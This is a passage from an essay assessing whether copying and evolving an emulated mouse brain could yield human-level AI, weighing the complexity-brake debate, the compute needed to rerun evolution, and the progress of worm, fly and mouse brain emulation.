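In arguing for the brake, Allen and Greaves do not deny premise 2 altogether. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as conceding that the increase in complexity will end one day, because the brain is a finite set of neurons that operates by physical principles, but they doubt that anyone will understand it soon. They also seem to reject premise 3 in one place where, according to the science writer Matt Ridley, they claimed that evolution had precisely shaped every structure in the brain to do a particular thing.

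They argue that copying a brain wouldn't get around the problem. In a passage quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they compare it to simulating a bird's flight. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would not be enough, because the programmer would also need to know how all the parts work together.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had used the title of his book, *The Singularity Is Near*, apparently without reading it. He then defended his law by comparing it to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict where a single gas particle will go, but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. He argued that individual technology projects are likewise unpredictable, while the overall price and performance of computing follow a smooth path.

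The gas analogy fits computer chips better than neuroscience. Many companies and inventions contribute to the price of computing, so their successes and failures can average out. A theory of how the cortex works might depend on one or two discoveries, which would make its timing hard to predict, like the path of a single gas particle.

Kurzweil had a stronger argument against the claim that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique. He said the genome could not hold that much design information, so the cortex must consist of repeated parts. In the article he estimated that the cortex has on the order of a billion pattern-recognising mechanisms. In *How to Create a Mind*, according to Ridley, he put the number at about 300 million. On either estimate, there would be far less to understand than the number of neurons suggests.

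Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it. He proposed studying how each type of neuron works and how the brain's functional modules are connected, then using the findings to guide AI design. So he agreed with Allen and Greaves that neuroscientists have to understand something about the brain, but disagreed with them about how much and how long it would take.

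Others defended the singularity by rejecting that shared assumption. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argues that sufficiently detailed scans would let people simulate brains they didn't understand. The economist Robin Hanson, in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, compares this to running an old program on a new computer with an emulator, which doesn't require understanding the program. But he adds that people copying a brain would need a model of how every kind of brain cell processes signals. That partly answers the point about the bird. They would have to know what each part does, but not why the parts together produce flight or thought.

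AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, judged that Allen and Greaves gave too little support for their claims about the speed of progress. It wanted comparable measures of achievement in neuroscience and AI, because saying that progress is slow and the distance great doesn't show that scientists will miss a particular date. Allen's own research institute has since become fairly optimistic about copying brains. Its *how far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that researchers may be only several years away from reproducing how a small animal's brain functions. Success would not refute the complexity brake, because researchers might copy the brain without understanding the animal any better.

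### Complicated things that people understand

Having many parts doesn't by itself make a brain impossible to understand. A car engine has hundreds of parts, but mechanics understand it because it divides into systems for fuel, ignition, cooling and lubrication, which affect each other in only a few ways. A mechanic can learn about the cooling system while ignoring most of the rest. She can also ignore almost everything about the metal except that it is strong and conducts heat.

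The fact that biological intelligence evolved doesn't show that it is too complex to understand. The heart evolved too, and the other organs depend on it completely, but William Harvey worked out in the seventeenth century that it is a pump. Admittedly, a heart has one main job and a brain has many. Although Marcus writes about kluges, he does not think complexity settles the matter. Freethought Blogs' *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015) warns fellow sceptics that relying on complexity alone invites Marcus's comparison with what people thought about flying two hundred years ago.

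Critics who conclude that the brain is unintelligible because it is complex need at least two more claims. One is that the brain doesn't divide into parts that researchers can study more or less separately, because what each part does depends on the state of too many others. Engineers have evolved at least one circuit on a chip that was hard to analyse for this sort of reason. The other is that nobody could explain how the brain learns or plans if they left out most of the details. If either claim were false, researchers could study a mouse's brain somewhat as mechanics study an engine, either part by part or while ignoring most of the details.

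Both claims would also have to be true of the parts of the brain that matter for general intelligence. As Byrnes argues, engineers could ignore the other parts, even if they were too complex to understand.

Neuroscientists who call the brain incomprehensible often have a much higher standard of understanding in mind. In *Understanding the Brain*, Downes quotes the neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman, who compares the brain to New York City. The data about New York are available, but too much is going on at once for anyone to hold the city in their head. That is true, but people still understand how its subway works and why its rents are high. Someone founding a new city could learn a lot from New York without knowing what all its residents were doing.

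The same goes for several researchers in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?*. One researcher doubts that we will ever fully understand the brain, because scientists can always ask more detailed questions. Another wonders whether people can fully understand something they didn't make. Premise 2 requires only enough understanding to build something that learns in a similar way.

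A more practical worry is that nobody has a complete list of the brain's parts. In the Allen Institute's *5 unsolved mysteries about the brain*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch asks how anyone can understand the whole brain without knowing how many different components it has. Researchers already have such a list for the neurons of the fruit fly, and it is useful, but they still have to find out what most of the types on it do.

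Gerald Edelman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on antibodies before turning to the brain, objected that every brain is unique and constantly changing. IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum* reports his point that the same stimulus never produces the same set of signals twice. This is an obstacle to studying living animals, but it would be a smaller one with an emulation, which researchers could reset to an earlier state. Brains that have learned different things could also still share a learning algorithm.

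### What a mouse might not have

Someone could accept everything so far about the mouse and still deny premise 4. On Yudkowsky's account, our ancestors evolved ever more complex systems that lacked general intelligence, until they had all the pieces it required and it arose by accident. If so, a mouse's brain would contain many of the pieces but not the arrangement that makes a person intelligent. Scientists might understand that brain completely and still have no way of telling what was missing.

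Promoters of early neural networks boasted that the networks used the same parallel architecture as the human brain. Yudkowsky replied that they should have claimed at most the architecture of an earthworm's brain. A principle that people share with earthworms can't by itself explain why people are so much cleverer, and the same is true of any principle that people share with mice.

On the other hand, mice are much closer to us than earthworms are. The Queensland Brain Institute dates the basic pattern of connections in vertebrate brains to about 500 million years ago, and the forebrain developed further when mammals appeared about 200 million years ago. A mouse has a six-layered cortex, as people do. Yudkowsky also supposes that the first steps towards human intelligence involved only a little new machinery. If so, understanding a mouse's brain might give engineers most of what they need.

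But a small addition can be very hard to guess. An alphabet adds only a few dozen symbols to a spoken language, and people talked for tens of thousands of years before anyone invented one.

Critics of premise 4 therefore have to show that human brains differ from mouse brains in design, not just in size. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* warns that programming a network of neurons and then vastly enlarging it would be a "dead end trap" that wasted billions of dollars, but doesn't explain why. If people are cleverer mainly because they have more cortex of the same kind, enlarging the network might well work. The objection would be much stronger if general intelligence required some mechanism that human brains have and mouse brains lack.

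## Improving a copied brain without understanding it: selection, social pressure and faster hardware

Farmers bred heavier cattle and tamer dogs for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Some people think engineers could improve an emulated mouse brain in much the same way. They wouldn't need to learn from it how a mouse thinks (premise 2), and it wouldn't matter whether a few general principles underlay that thinking (premise 3). Allen and Greaves's complexity brake would then slow neuroscience but not AI.

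The engineers would still need a working copy to start from (premise 1). They would also need a series of small improvements leading from a mouse's abilities to a person's, each easy enough to find by trial and error and useful enough to notice.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives a reason to doubt that copying alone would lead to greater intelligence. He calls a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it wouldn't produce more intelligent children. Emulation has the same limitation, because beyond a certain point, improving it only makes the copy more accurate. Chalmers does think artificial evolution is extendible, since people can improve the procedure and run it for longer. He also thinks emulation could help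 them find an extendible method. So an emulated mouse might be a useful starting point if some other process could improve it.

### What would vary

Selection could improve an emulated mouse without anyone knowing why the best versions do better. Researchers would make 1,000 slightly different copies of the mouse and give them all the same tests, such as finding food in unfamiliar mazes. They would keep the ten best, make a hundred altered copies of each, and repeat the process.

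Making the altered copies is difficult because a scan of an adult brain contains only the finished brain, without the genes or the growth that produced it. When living mice breed, their pups inherit different genes, which change how their brains develop. Suppose a mutation makes the cells that produce neurons divide one more time. The pup may end up with many more cortical neurons, and normal growth will wire them in.

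Cotra (2020) points out in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* that evolution searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, a much smaller set than all possible large brains. The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information, and a mouse's is about the same size. By contrast, an emulated mouse with 70 million neurons would have between 7 billion and 700 billion adjustable parameters, based on Schons's estimate of 100 to 10,000 per neuron. Randomly changing a few of them would usually have no noticeable effect, and many of the changes with larger effects would be harmful.

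Engineers could instead vary a few settings that affect the whole brain, such as how readily synapses change or how strongly a neurotransmitter acts. Shanahan's simulated caffeine is an example. This would probably produce some gains, because evolution may have rejected improvements that would require a mouse to find more food, and an emulation doesn't need food. But drugs already alter such settings in living animals, and none has made a mouse nearly as clever as a monkey.

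Another possibility is to breed living mice and scan only those that perform best. That would supply real genes, but selection would be no faster than ordinary breeding, and the emulation would contribute nothing to it.

The remaining option is to add a model of development, so that researchers could mutate an artificial genome and grow a brain from it. Cotra doubts that researchers could quickly design an architecture as compact as a genome. They would have to understand how the genome codes for the brain's development, or invent another scheme that worked at least as well. Either would take a great deal of understanding, which selection was supposed to make unnecessary.

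Researchers would also have to choose the test carefully. From the 1920s, the psychologist Robert Tryon bred one line of rats that made few errors in a particular maze and another that made many. Within about seven generations, the two lines' scores hardly overlapped. But when another psychologist, L. V. Searle, later gave their descendants a range of other tasks, the "maze-bright" rats weren't generally better learners. They differed from the others more in what motivated and frightened them, so Tryon had selected for something other than intelligence.

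### Moravec's robots

Moravec wanted robots to be tested in the market. In his essay on Edge, he argued that a robot industry would retrace the evolution of vertebrates. Animals with specialised signalling cells emerged about half a billion years ago. He estimated that the mass of the largest nervous systems had doubled about every 15 million years since then, from a fraction of a microgram to several kilograms, which is about 33 doublings.

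The power of personal computers had doubled every year since the mid-1990s. Moravec judged that a PC in 2000 was comparable to the nervous system of an insect or a one-centimetre fish, and that humanlike power was thirty years away. He expected robot makers to use each increase as it came. Customers would buy the robots that coped best with real homes and workplaces, and the makers would base their next models on those. Each model would have to be good enough to sell, just as each of our ancestors had to be good enough to survive in its own time. He thought this process needed no great intellectual leaps, since "when insight fails, Darwinian trial and error will suffice".

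Trial and error produced people, as Moravec's argument requires, but it also produced lizards, which have survived for hundreds of millions of years without becoming much like us. A company could likewise keep selling floor-cleaning robots without making them any better at conversation. Brain size, his measure of progress, is also questionable, because whales and elephants have larger brains than people. His argument also gives little support to breeding emulated mice, because he was describing robots whose makers could change the design when they had an idea. He expected engineers to understand simulated nervous systems too poorly to do that.

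### The cost of rerunning evolution

If trial and error produced human intelligence once, a powerful enough computer might be able to repeat the process. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated how much computing power that would take. They counted only the evolution of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. They left out most of the history of life because engineers can run computers on electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells.

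Most of the neurons in their estimate belong to insects. There are about 10¹⁹ insects (a 1 followed by 19 zeros), and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, roughly 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals. Simulating a neuron takes about 1,000 arithmetical operations per second in a very simple model and about 1.2 million in an electrically realistic one. More detailed models would need up to 10,000 times as many operations as the realistic one, and models that treat groups of neurons together would need up to 1,000 times fewer than the simple one. To fit a billion years into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life:

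10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × (1 to 10¹⁰ operations) = 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second

The published range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. Its upper end follows from these figures, but its lower end seems to be a thousand times too low. Even the published lower end is 10¹⁵ times what the fastest computer managed in 2012, which was about 10¹⁶ operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom noted that commodity computers were taking about 6.7 years to improve tenfold. At that rate, they would improve only about 10¹⁵-fold in a century. Bostrom gave the same range in *Superintelligence*, where he compared it with a newer fastest computer that managed 3.39 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

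Cotra's median estimate is a total of about 10⁴¹ operations, which is some 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution multiplied by 10²⁵ operations per second for all the animals alive at a time. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range is about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations, close to Cotra's number. If the world had 40 million leading AI chips, as *AI 2027* forecast for the end of 2026, and each performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, together they would take about 80 billion years to perform 10⁴¹ operations.

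Starting from an emulated mouse should save most of this. Mice and people have a common ancestor that lived perhaps 80 million years ago. As a rough illustration, suppose that our line of descent since then has averaged a million living animals with a billion neurons each. At one operation per neuron per second, their brains performed about 2.5 × 10³⁰ operations, which the same 40 million chips could repeat in two years. But a faithful emulation needs fairly realistic neurons, and with electrically realistic ones the chips would need more than two million years. The calculation also understates the search required, because it counts only the line that led to people. Other descendants of the same ancestor, such as rabbits and rats, have had just as long to evolve but have not reached human-level intelligence.

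Evolution may also have reached human-level intelligence by luck. Shulman and Bostrom describe a possibility they call Hard Intelligence, in which this happens on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Anyone who evolved on one of those rare planets would still see that evolution had succeeded there, so our existence alone can't show that success was likely.

In a set of slides on the same question, Shulman observes that octopuses, crows and elephants all became fairly intelligent after their lineages split from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. This suggests that intelligence like theirs evolves relatively easily, unless that ancestor's nervous system was unusually easy to build on. But the step from a chimpanzee, a crow or an octopus to a person could still be very hard, and a project that started with a mouse brain would still have to take it.

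### How a directed search could be cheaper

Researchers wouldn't have to repeat evolution's waste. Natural selection often worked on things unrelated to intelligence, such as the long contest between immune systems and parasites. Where animals died young, a better ability to learn had little time to help them. The same lethal mutations kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding these inefficiencies could plausibly cut the computation needed by many factors of ten, but they can't say whether it would be 5, 10 or 25. They think closing the gap between the computation needed and what is available might take as many as thirty.

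In a comment on Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that a successful rerun of evolution would be worth around $500 billion. Spending that much on supercomputers would still leave too little computing power, by 10 to 20 orders of magnitude. He suggested three ways to reduce the shortfall.

The largest saving would come from assessing many similar variants at once. Evolution has to try each mutation in a real animal. A programmer training a neural network can use gradient descent, which calculates from one trial how the result would change if each parameter were slightly higher or lower. Christiano thought assessing variants together in this way could save ten orders of magnitude. Shorter tests could save about five more, since an hour in a carefully designed environment might reveal as much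 about a person's fitness as a lifetime in nature. Better choices about which mutations to try, and how often, might save a few more. He put the chance that a clean theoretical understanding of evolution would have made the project feasible at the time at more than 1%, which he called "quite a frightening prospect".

Gradient descent is a proven method, since companies use it to train today's AI systems. But it works best when a small change in a parameter produces a small change in the output, whereas a neuron either fires or doesn't. Programmers have ways around this. If these work well, though, the engineers will be training a neural network in the usual way from an unusual starting point, and it's unclear why that starting point should be a copied mouse brain.

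Researchers can't combine the shorter test with the small search space of a compact genome. If they mutate an artificial genome, each new brain has to grow and learn before they can test it. They can skip that stage by altering a copy of an adult brain, but then they have to search through billions of separate settings. An emulation makes it easy to alter adult copies but doesn't help with mutating a genome.

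Another commenter replied that the published estimates covered only the simulated neurons and left out the computation needed to test them, which Bostrom himself thought was typically the largest part. Animals evolved in the real world, so nothing had to be simulated to test them. Shulman and Bostrom thought a much simpler simulated world would probably be enough, and might even work better if its designers made it reward abstract reasoning. The commenter also objected that nobody knew what series of problems would favour general intelligence over an assortment of specialised tricks, and this is harder to answer. A third participant saw an advantage in selecting on test scores, because researchers would know how clever their creatures were at each stage. But such scores may not measure general ability. Tryon bred rats for their performance in a maze, and they were not consistently better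 at other tasks.

### Social pressure

Researchers might not have to design the tests if the creatures could test one another. Unlike a maze, a rival can get cleverer, so the tests could get harder as the mice improve. According to the social brain hypothesis, primates evolved large brains mainly to deal with other primates. They had to remember who was allied with whom, cooperate with some, deceive others and avoid being deceived. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar gave the idea much of its support in the 1990s by finding that primate species living in larger groups tended to have more neocortex relative to the rest of the brain.

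Later evidence made it harder to claim that social pressure was the main cause of large primate brains. In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), DeCasien, Williams and Higham compared more than 140 primate species, using more data and a more up-to-date family tree than earlier work had. Diet predicted brain size better than group size or mating system did. Fruit-eaters had brains about 25% larger than leaf-eaters of the same body size. Finding ripe fruit may require a better memory, or fruit may just provide the energy to run a larger brain. The study doesn't rule out an effect of social life, because group size is a crude measure of how complicated the animals' relationships are.

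Simulations can show whether the proposed mechanism works. Scientific American's *Cooperative Neural Networks Suggest How Intelligence Evolved* describes one from 2012, by Luke McNally of Trinity College Dublin and his colleagues, in which small neural networks played two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players do well if they cooperate, but each is tempted to betray the other. In the snowdrift game, each player would like the other to clear the road, but if neither digs, both stay stuck. Networks that scored well had more offspring, and a random mutation could give an offspring extra nodes, which work roughly like neurons. McNally's team ran ten experiments of 50,000 generations and measured intelligence by the number of nodes.

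As networks with more nodes appeared, cooperation increased, and the advantage of having still more nodes rose sharply. Selection for larger networks was strongest while the population was changing from little cooperation to a lot. Some networks learned to cooperate at first and cheat later, and others became better at catching the cheats. This shows that cooperation and cheating can drive an arms race, but not that the winners would be good at anything else. Node count is a poor measure of general intelligence, and there was no selection for more intelligence than the two games required.

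In 2019 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI obtained more varied behaviour by training players in a simulated game of hide-and-seek with reinforcement learning, in which a program becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. The hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes, the seekers learned to climb over using ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. Nobody had programmed these tactics. But the players practised over hundreds of millions of rounds, the designers had supplied the boxes, ramps and score, and each new tactic was a better way to play the same game.

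In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) evolved agents without a score. The agents live on a grid of land and water with up to about a million squares, and the largest populations exceeded 60,000. They must collect water, energy and biomass, the material they need to make offspring. Each agent has a small neural network of 10,000 to 25,000 parameters, and its offspring inherits a copy with a little random noise added. In some experiments, agents can also kill an agent in front of them and eat what it was carrying. The agents have no goal, but those that gather more leave more descendants.

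Agents with a built-in compass evolved to travel far inland for food and return to the water. Those that could see nearby squares became better at foraging and attacking. These behaviours appeared more reliably in larger worlds. In John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, the project's leader, Aaron Walsman of Harvard's Kempner Institute, explains that a large population is less likely to die out if something goes wrong early on, so useful behaviour has time to become established.

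This experiment is the closest of the three to natural evolution, but its agents are very simple. They have no memory and can't learn during their lives, which is partly why one chip can run the largest world for two million steps in about ten hours. An emulated mouse would have at least 280,000 times as many parameters as one of them. Walsman says the work isn't aimed at a new way of engineering AI in the near term, and that he doesn't know what it would take to evolve a virtual octopus or bird.

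Mice have lived among other mice for millions of years. A thousand emulated mice in a shared cage would put pressure on each other, but that pressure would need inherited differences to act on. If the mice could only learn, they would presumably just gain social experience, as ordinary mice do.

### Speed, copies and size

Faster hardware seems the easiest improvement because it doesn't require anyone to alter the brain, but it may not make the brain more intelligent. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a system that only runs faster hasn't become more intelligent. A mouse emulation at a thousand times normal speed would live through two years in less than 18 hours, but it would do what the slower emulation would have done in the same surroundings. If a mouse can't learn algebra in a lifetime, the faster emulation couldn't either.

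Time limits people more than it limits mice, because a person with enough paper and patience can carry out any computer program by hand, while a mouse can't follow the instructions. So in principle, a person who thought a million times faster could solve many problems that are now out of reach.

Bostrom distinguishes minds that are superior in speed, in numbers or in quality of thought. The same reading group's *Superintelligence 5* summarises his view that each kind could eventually produce the others. That seems right for minds that can do engineering. Chalmers describes how human-level AIs might double the speed of computers with every two years of their own work. After the first doubling they would think twice as fast, so the second would take one year, the third six months, and so on. If nothing got in the way, the whole series would finish within four years. A mouse's mind could not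 start this process, because it could not design a computer at any speed.

Copies have the same limitation. A thousand copies of a mouse could not divide an engineering project among themselves as a thousand copies of a good engineer could, because none of them could do engineering. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes hypothetical geniuses that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, copy themselves and trade experiences, and it distinguishes these abilities from improvements in the quality of an AI's cognition. Adding neurons is different, because it might improve the quality of a mouse's thinking if engineers knew how to wire them in.

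Speed does help when people, or a selection procedure, can use the extra time. Neuroscientists could finish experiments sooner, and breeders could get through more generations. The gain depends on how fast an emulation can run. *Superintelligence 5* cites Bostrom's claim that digital components could be ten million times faster than neurons, but a computer needs many operations to imitate one neuron.

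In one published costing of human brain emulation, the estimated top speed is only about five times real time with current connections between chips. The computer simulates the whole brain in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and every chip must finish a step before any can begin the next. At five times real time, each step can take at most 20 microseconds. Calculating the neurons' activity takes about 11 of those, which leaves about 9 for everything else, including communication. At ten times real time, each step could take only 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the neuron calculations. Using more chips would reduce the calculation each one does but increase the number of messages between them.

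### Ten thousand generations of mice

Suppose that researchers did have a model of development and wanted to breed emulated mice for 10,000 generations. A mouse takes about ten weeks from conception until it can have young of its own:

10,000 × 10 weeks = 100,000 weeks, or about 1,900 years

At five times real speed, the project would take about 385 years. To finish within ten years, the researchers would have to run the mice at about 190 times real speed.

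The same costing of human emulation gives a rough idea of the price. It assumes about 20,000 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, for one human brain, at $2 per chip per hour. If cost scales in proportion to the number of neurons, a mouse with 70 million neurons needs about 16 chips. This assumes that mouse neurons have as many synapses as human ones and need the same level of detail. A population of 1,000 would need about 16,000 chips and cost about $33,000 an hour, or $285 million a year. Over 385 years, the total would be about $110 billion, not including simulated bodies, cages or tests. A population of 60,000, as in the Kempner experiments, would need almost a million chips. These estimates of time and cost are probably too high, because chips will presumably improve long before the project ends. However, researchers would probably need more than one attempt.

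If researchers altered adult brains and tested each one for an hour, they could avoid nearly all the waiting. Ten thousand generations would take 83 days at five times real speed and cost about $65 million, which a large AI company could easily afford.

Researchers would learn little from each round of selection. Picking the best of 1,000 random variants provides at most about 10 bits of information, since ten yes-or-no answers can single out one of 1,024 possibilities. If each generation descends from a single winner, 10,000 generations provide about 100,000 bits, or 12 kilobytes. Other breeding schemes can extract more, and gradient descent much more. In a genome, 12 kilobytes of well-chosen changes might improve a brain considerably, because one gene can affect millions of neurons in a coordinated way. But an adult mouse emulation has at least 7 billion separate parameters, so the researchers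 would have about one bit of guidance for every 70,000 of them.

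## How far the copying of small brains has got

Researchers need an emulated mouse before they can study it, breed from it or speed it up (premise 1), and nobody has one. Nobody has a complete emulation of even the worm C. elegans, which has only 302 neurons.

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) scored existing models of worms, fish, flies, rodents and people on ten aspects of realism. Every model lacked some of them. They count a model as an emulation only if it behaves like the animal for the same internal reasons. To build one, modellers need the brain's wiring and recordings of its activity, but they have never had a complete set of both for any animal. The table shows how far this work had got by late 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues and Schons's guide.

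| Animal | Wiring mapped and checked | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | about ten animals | about 50% |
| Young zebrafish | parts only; checking under way | about 80% |
| Adult fruit fly | two animals | about 1% |
| Mouse | a few neurons within 0.2% of the brain | 1–2% |

Brain activity is easiest to record in young zebrafish because light passes through them. A fly's brain contains air-filled tubes that scatter light. A mouse's brain is so large that microscopes can follow single cells only in the outermost millimetre or so.

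### Forty years with the worm's wiring

White and colleagues published the worm's wiring in 1986, and there is still no convincing digital worm. People who doubt that emulation will ever work often cite this. Schons replies that small animals can be harder to record than large ones. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that current software can't follow.

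The 1986 map was also less complete than it sounds. White's team pieced it together from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. Later maps showed that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Researchers have directly measured the electrical properties of only a few worm neurons, so modellers have to estimate the rest from similar cells or other species.

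OpenWorm, an international collaboration, has worked on the problem since 2011. Its stated aim is to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014, *OpenWorm*). By 2018 the project's simulated worm could crawl, but signals ran only from the neurons to the body, so it couldn't sense the results of its movements.

In 2024 a Chinese team built BAAIWorm, a model of a worm in which the brain, body and surroundings affect one another. It includes 136 of the worm's neurons, each divided into tiny compartments, with 14 types of ion channel (the pores that let electric charge in and out of a cell). The neurons drive 96 muscles in a soft simulated body. As the body moves through simulated fluid, the worm senses changes in the concentration of a chemical and zigzags towards the source, as real worms do.

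That is the only behaviour BAAIWorm reproduces. The team checked its digital neurons against electrical recordings from five real ones and extended the results to the others by grouping similar cells. It then searched for synapse strengths that made the network's activity resemble recordings from living worms. The resemblance is close, but it's weak evidence that the strengths are right, because the team chose them to produce it. Removing the synapses made the virtual worm worse at moving forward, which shows that the connections matter but not that they are accurate.

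In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues at Princeton tested directly how much the wiring reveals. They used light to activate single neurons, one every 30 seconds, and watched which other neurons in the head responded. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. They called a pair functionally connected if activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second, directly or through other neurons. Of the pairs tested, 1,310 (6%) met their strict statistical standard.

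They then simulated the same experiment using the connectome and compared the results. The wiring did contain some information, since neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other than neurons several steps apart, and pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But the predictions were poor overall. Their R² was below zero, which means they were less accurate than guessing the average every time. Many pairs with direct synapses had no functional connection, and some pairs responded strongly when the simulation predicted almost no response.

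To test whether wrongly guessed connection strengths alone explained the mismatch, Randi and colleagues fitted the strength and sign of every connection to their own measurements, without adding connections. The agreement improved but remained poor. They also tested 18 mutant worms that couldn't release certain signalling molecules normally, and the responses in these worms matched the wiring somewhat better. In a normal worm, such molecules can drift from one neuron to others that it doesn't touch, sometimes taking effect in less than a second. Worms have more than 300 signalling molecules of this kind, called neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that accounts for them.

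The worms in the Princeton experiment couldn't move and were less active than normal ones, so some connections may have seemed weaker than they usually are. Still, the results are discouraging for anyone hoping to build an emulation from a connectome alone. They are more encouraging for modellers who can make similar measurements, because the measured responses predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* has already compared the measurements with the responses of a simulated core of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards.

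Another approach is to ignore the wiring and train a neural network on recordings of neural activity. In 2024 Simeon and colleagues did this with data from 284 worms and could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Judging by how quickly the errors shrank as they added data, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Such a network still wouldn't be an emulation, because its internal structure would be nothing like a worm's.

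### What the fly's wiring predicts

Wiring has been more useful in the fly. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) used the connectome to build a simulation of more than 127,000 neurons. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Its predicted neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits other neurons, and the number of synapses determines how strongly. The team fitted only one number, the effect of a single synapse, which is the same throughout the brain. They chose a value at which stimulating the neurons that taste sugar drove a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

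They then activated other taste neurons in the model, as well as neurons that sense movement of the antennae, and noted which cells became active. They also silenced cells to see which ones were needed for feeding and grooming. They compared the results with recordings from real flies and with the behaviour of flies in which the same neurons had been switched on or off. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct. They also found from the model that one class of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

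With only one number to adjust, the team could hardly have tuned the model to fit so many results, so most of the success must come from the wiring. But the 91% is hard to interpret. Some predictions were about whether a particular neuron affects a particular behaviour, and if most neurons don't, always guessing "no effect" would also score well. Feeding and grooming are also well-studied responses to simple stimuli. The model leaves out gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between neurons, and its neurons are silent until stimulated. It has not been shown to fly, court or learn.

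The choice of test may partly explain why the fly's wiring seems so much more informative than the worm's. Randi and colleagues measured the size of the response in every pair of neurons they could, while Shiu's team focused on two circuits that biologists already understood fairly well. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) have proposed measuring how neurons influence each other throughout the fly's brain. Only about 0.01% of possible pairs are connected by synapses. If the other pairs have no direct influence on each other, researchers could ignore them and do roughly 10,000 times less work, but the worm results are a reason to doubt that assumption.

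Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system, which consists of repeating columns of similar circuits. They took the number of synapses connecting each type of neuron to each other type from the wiring. They found the values they couldn't get from the wiring, such as the strength of each synapse, by training the network to detect motion in clips from an animated film.

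They didn't train it on recordings from flies, but its neurons came to behave like real ones. Some responded to brightening and others to darkening, and two types that detect motion in living flies responded most strongly to motion in the correct directions. The match depended heavily on the right wiring and on knowing which synapses were excitatory. The test compared the simulated neurons with known properties of real ones, so it doesn't give a hit rate comparable to Shiu's 91%.

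This suggests that modellers can make up for missing recordings if they know the wiring and what a circuit is for. Fly researchers already knew that this circuit detects motion, but nobody can describe the task of most of a mouse's cortex that precisely.

### Putting a copied brain in a body

Videos of virtual flies can make emulation look more advanced than it is. The NeuroMechFly project used X-ray scans to build a virtual fly body with 65 segments. It can walk, groom and follow a scent trail around obstacles. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a similar body that can also fly. But these movements come mainly from controllers that engineers designed or trained. When NeuroMechFly's virtual fly followed another fly, Lappalainen's model, which copies part of a fly's brain, processed the visual input, but an engineered controller produced the walking.

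Connecting Shiu's model to a virtual body would raise the same difficulty. The circuits that move a fly's legs and wings are mostly in its ventral nerve cord, which has about 33,000 neurons and is roughly equivalent to our spinal cord. The connectome Shiu used covers only the brain. Someone would therefore have to add a controller to turn the brain's signals into steps, and that controller might produce most of what impressed viewers.

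Anyone who claims to have put an emulated fly brain in a body should therefore show that the fly behaves much worse when the brain is replaced with randomly wired neurons or a few simple switches. They could also base more of the simulation on measured wiring. In 2025 researchers released a connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, with about 166,000 neurons.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse

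The largest piece of mouse brain mapped down to its synapses is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025, first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons there in a living mouse, for nearly 20 hours over six days. The team then sliced and imaged the same tissue. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and the images take up more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes).

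Having wiring and activity data from the same animal helps modellers greatly, because they don't have to guess how one individual's neurons correspond to another's. Researchers are collecting both from a whole zebrafish larva. They recorded the activity of 70,000 of its neurons, scanned its brain, and expected to finish the connectome in 2026.

The MICrONS map still needs a lot of work. By January 2025, people had checked the outgoing fibres of about 1,700 neurons, or 1.4% of the total. Many connections also lead to neurons outside the cube, so anyone modelling the cube alone would have to invent much of its input.

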